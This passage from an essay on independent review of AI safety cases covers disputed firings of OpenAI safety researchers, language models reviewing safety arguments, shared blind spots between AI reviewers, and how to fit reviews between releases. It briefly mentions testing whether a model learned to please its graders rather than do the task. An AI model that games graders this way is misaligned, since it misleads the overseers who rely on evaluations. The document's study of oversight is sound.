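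Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the reason it gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said that she had once needed access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

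OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. OpenAI told KJZZ that each researcher had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said that it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

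Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not published the evidence and the researchers have a stake in the outcome. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who do not know exactly what the three did wrong may say less to evaluators to be safe. The agreements announced in November only partly address this. Under Apollo's, evaluators contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved must involve the company before any substantive conversation. A written rule about what staff may share, published before an evaluation starts, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees.

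### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long safety case in minutes, so it could review every release even when releases are frequent. In a 2024 paper, *CoDefeater*, Usman Gohar and colleagues asked language models to find defeaters, or reasons for doubt, in safety arguments for two systems. The models found doubts that experts had already recorded and some plausible ones that the experts had not. The test covered only two systems, and reviewers can miss an important doubt in a long list of plausible ones.

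*Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), an independent commentary, reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review the alignment report for Opus 4.7. The model's published comment stated that Anthropic had prepared the assessment under time pressure, that some questions remained unanswered, and that the evidence about internal use was thinner than for earlier models. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 despite these criticisms.

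By the same account, Mythos Preview gave milder comments on the Opus 4.8 report. It found no false statements and made three suggestions, including a test for whether the model had learned to please its graders instead of doing the task. The commentator worries that this kind of review relies on a model that outsiders cannot verify. The second report might have been better, the reviewing model might have been less critical, or both. Planting flaws in a report to see whether the reviewer catches them could help show which.

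People also need to check what AI reviewers produce. The Hugging Face investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

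Shared blind spots are harder to detect than ordinary mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 of 100 flaws. If their misses are independent, only about nine flaws get past both. But if 20 of the flaws are of a kind neither can recognise, and each misses 10 of the other 80 at random, about 21 get past both. Adding more reviewers with the same weakness would not bring the number below 20.

Two models from one company may well share weaknesses, since the company probably trained them on similar data with similar methods. Two copies of the same model, one drafting the safety case and the other reviewing it, are likely to have even more in common. Barrett and colleagues make the related point, about human oversight, that AI systems are more likely than people to fail in the same way at once. Using models from different companies would help only with weaknesses the companies do not share.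 A human who reads the safety case before seeing the model's comments is a better safeguard, because the comments cannot steer that reader towards the same omissions.

### What fits between two releases

At the pace of Anthropic's Opus releases in 2026, reviewers have about 57 days between models. METR's 11-week study, Apollo's four-month pilot and the DeepMind review at one day a week would all take longer than that. The amount of work is not the main obstacle, since four person-months for every Opus release would come to about 26 person-months a year, or just over two full-time reviewers. Six people working full time could do one review in about three weeks if the work divided perfectly, but it would not, and the developer would also need time to answer.

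A quick independent reading fits more easily into a schedule of frequent releases. Several experienced reviewers could each spend a few days reading a new safety case alone, then combine their doubts. They could send it back at once if it did not define the harm, the system or the conditions of use, as Barrett and colleagues would have done with DeepMind's. This would catch missing parts and weak reasoning, but not a faulty test behind a well-written summary.

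Planted flaws also suit frequent releases, because a few spread over a year test the review process without adding a step to each release. AI reviewers are the best fit, and planted flaws would show how far to trust them. A full structured review belongs with the periodic risk report, or with a model that is a large step beyond the last one reviewed in full.

Embedded evaluators avoid some of the delay because they already know the system when a new version arrives. Over time, though, they become repeat auditors, who Short and her colleagues found record fewer violations. Replacing the whole team at once would lose what its members had learned. Replacing one of six evaluators every two months would renew the team within a year and always leave five who know the system.
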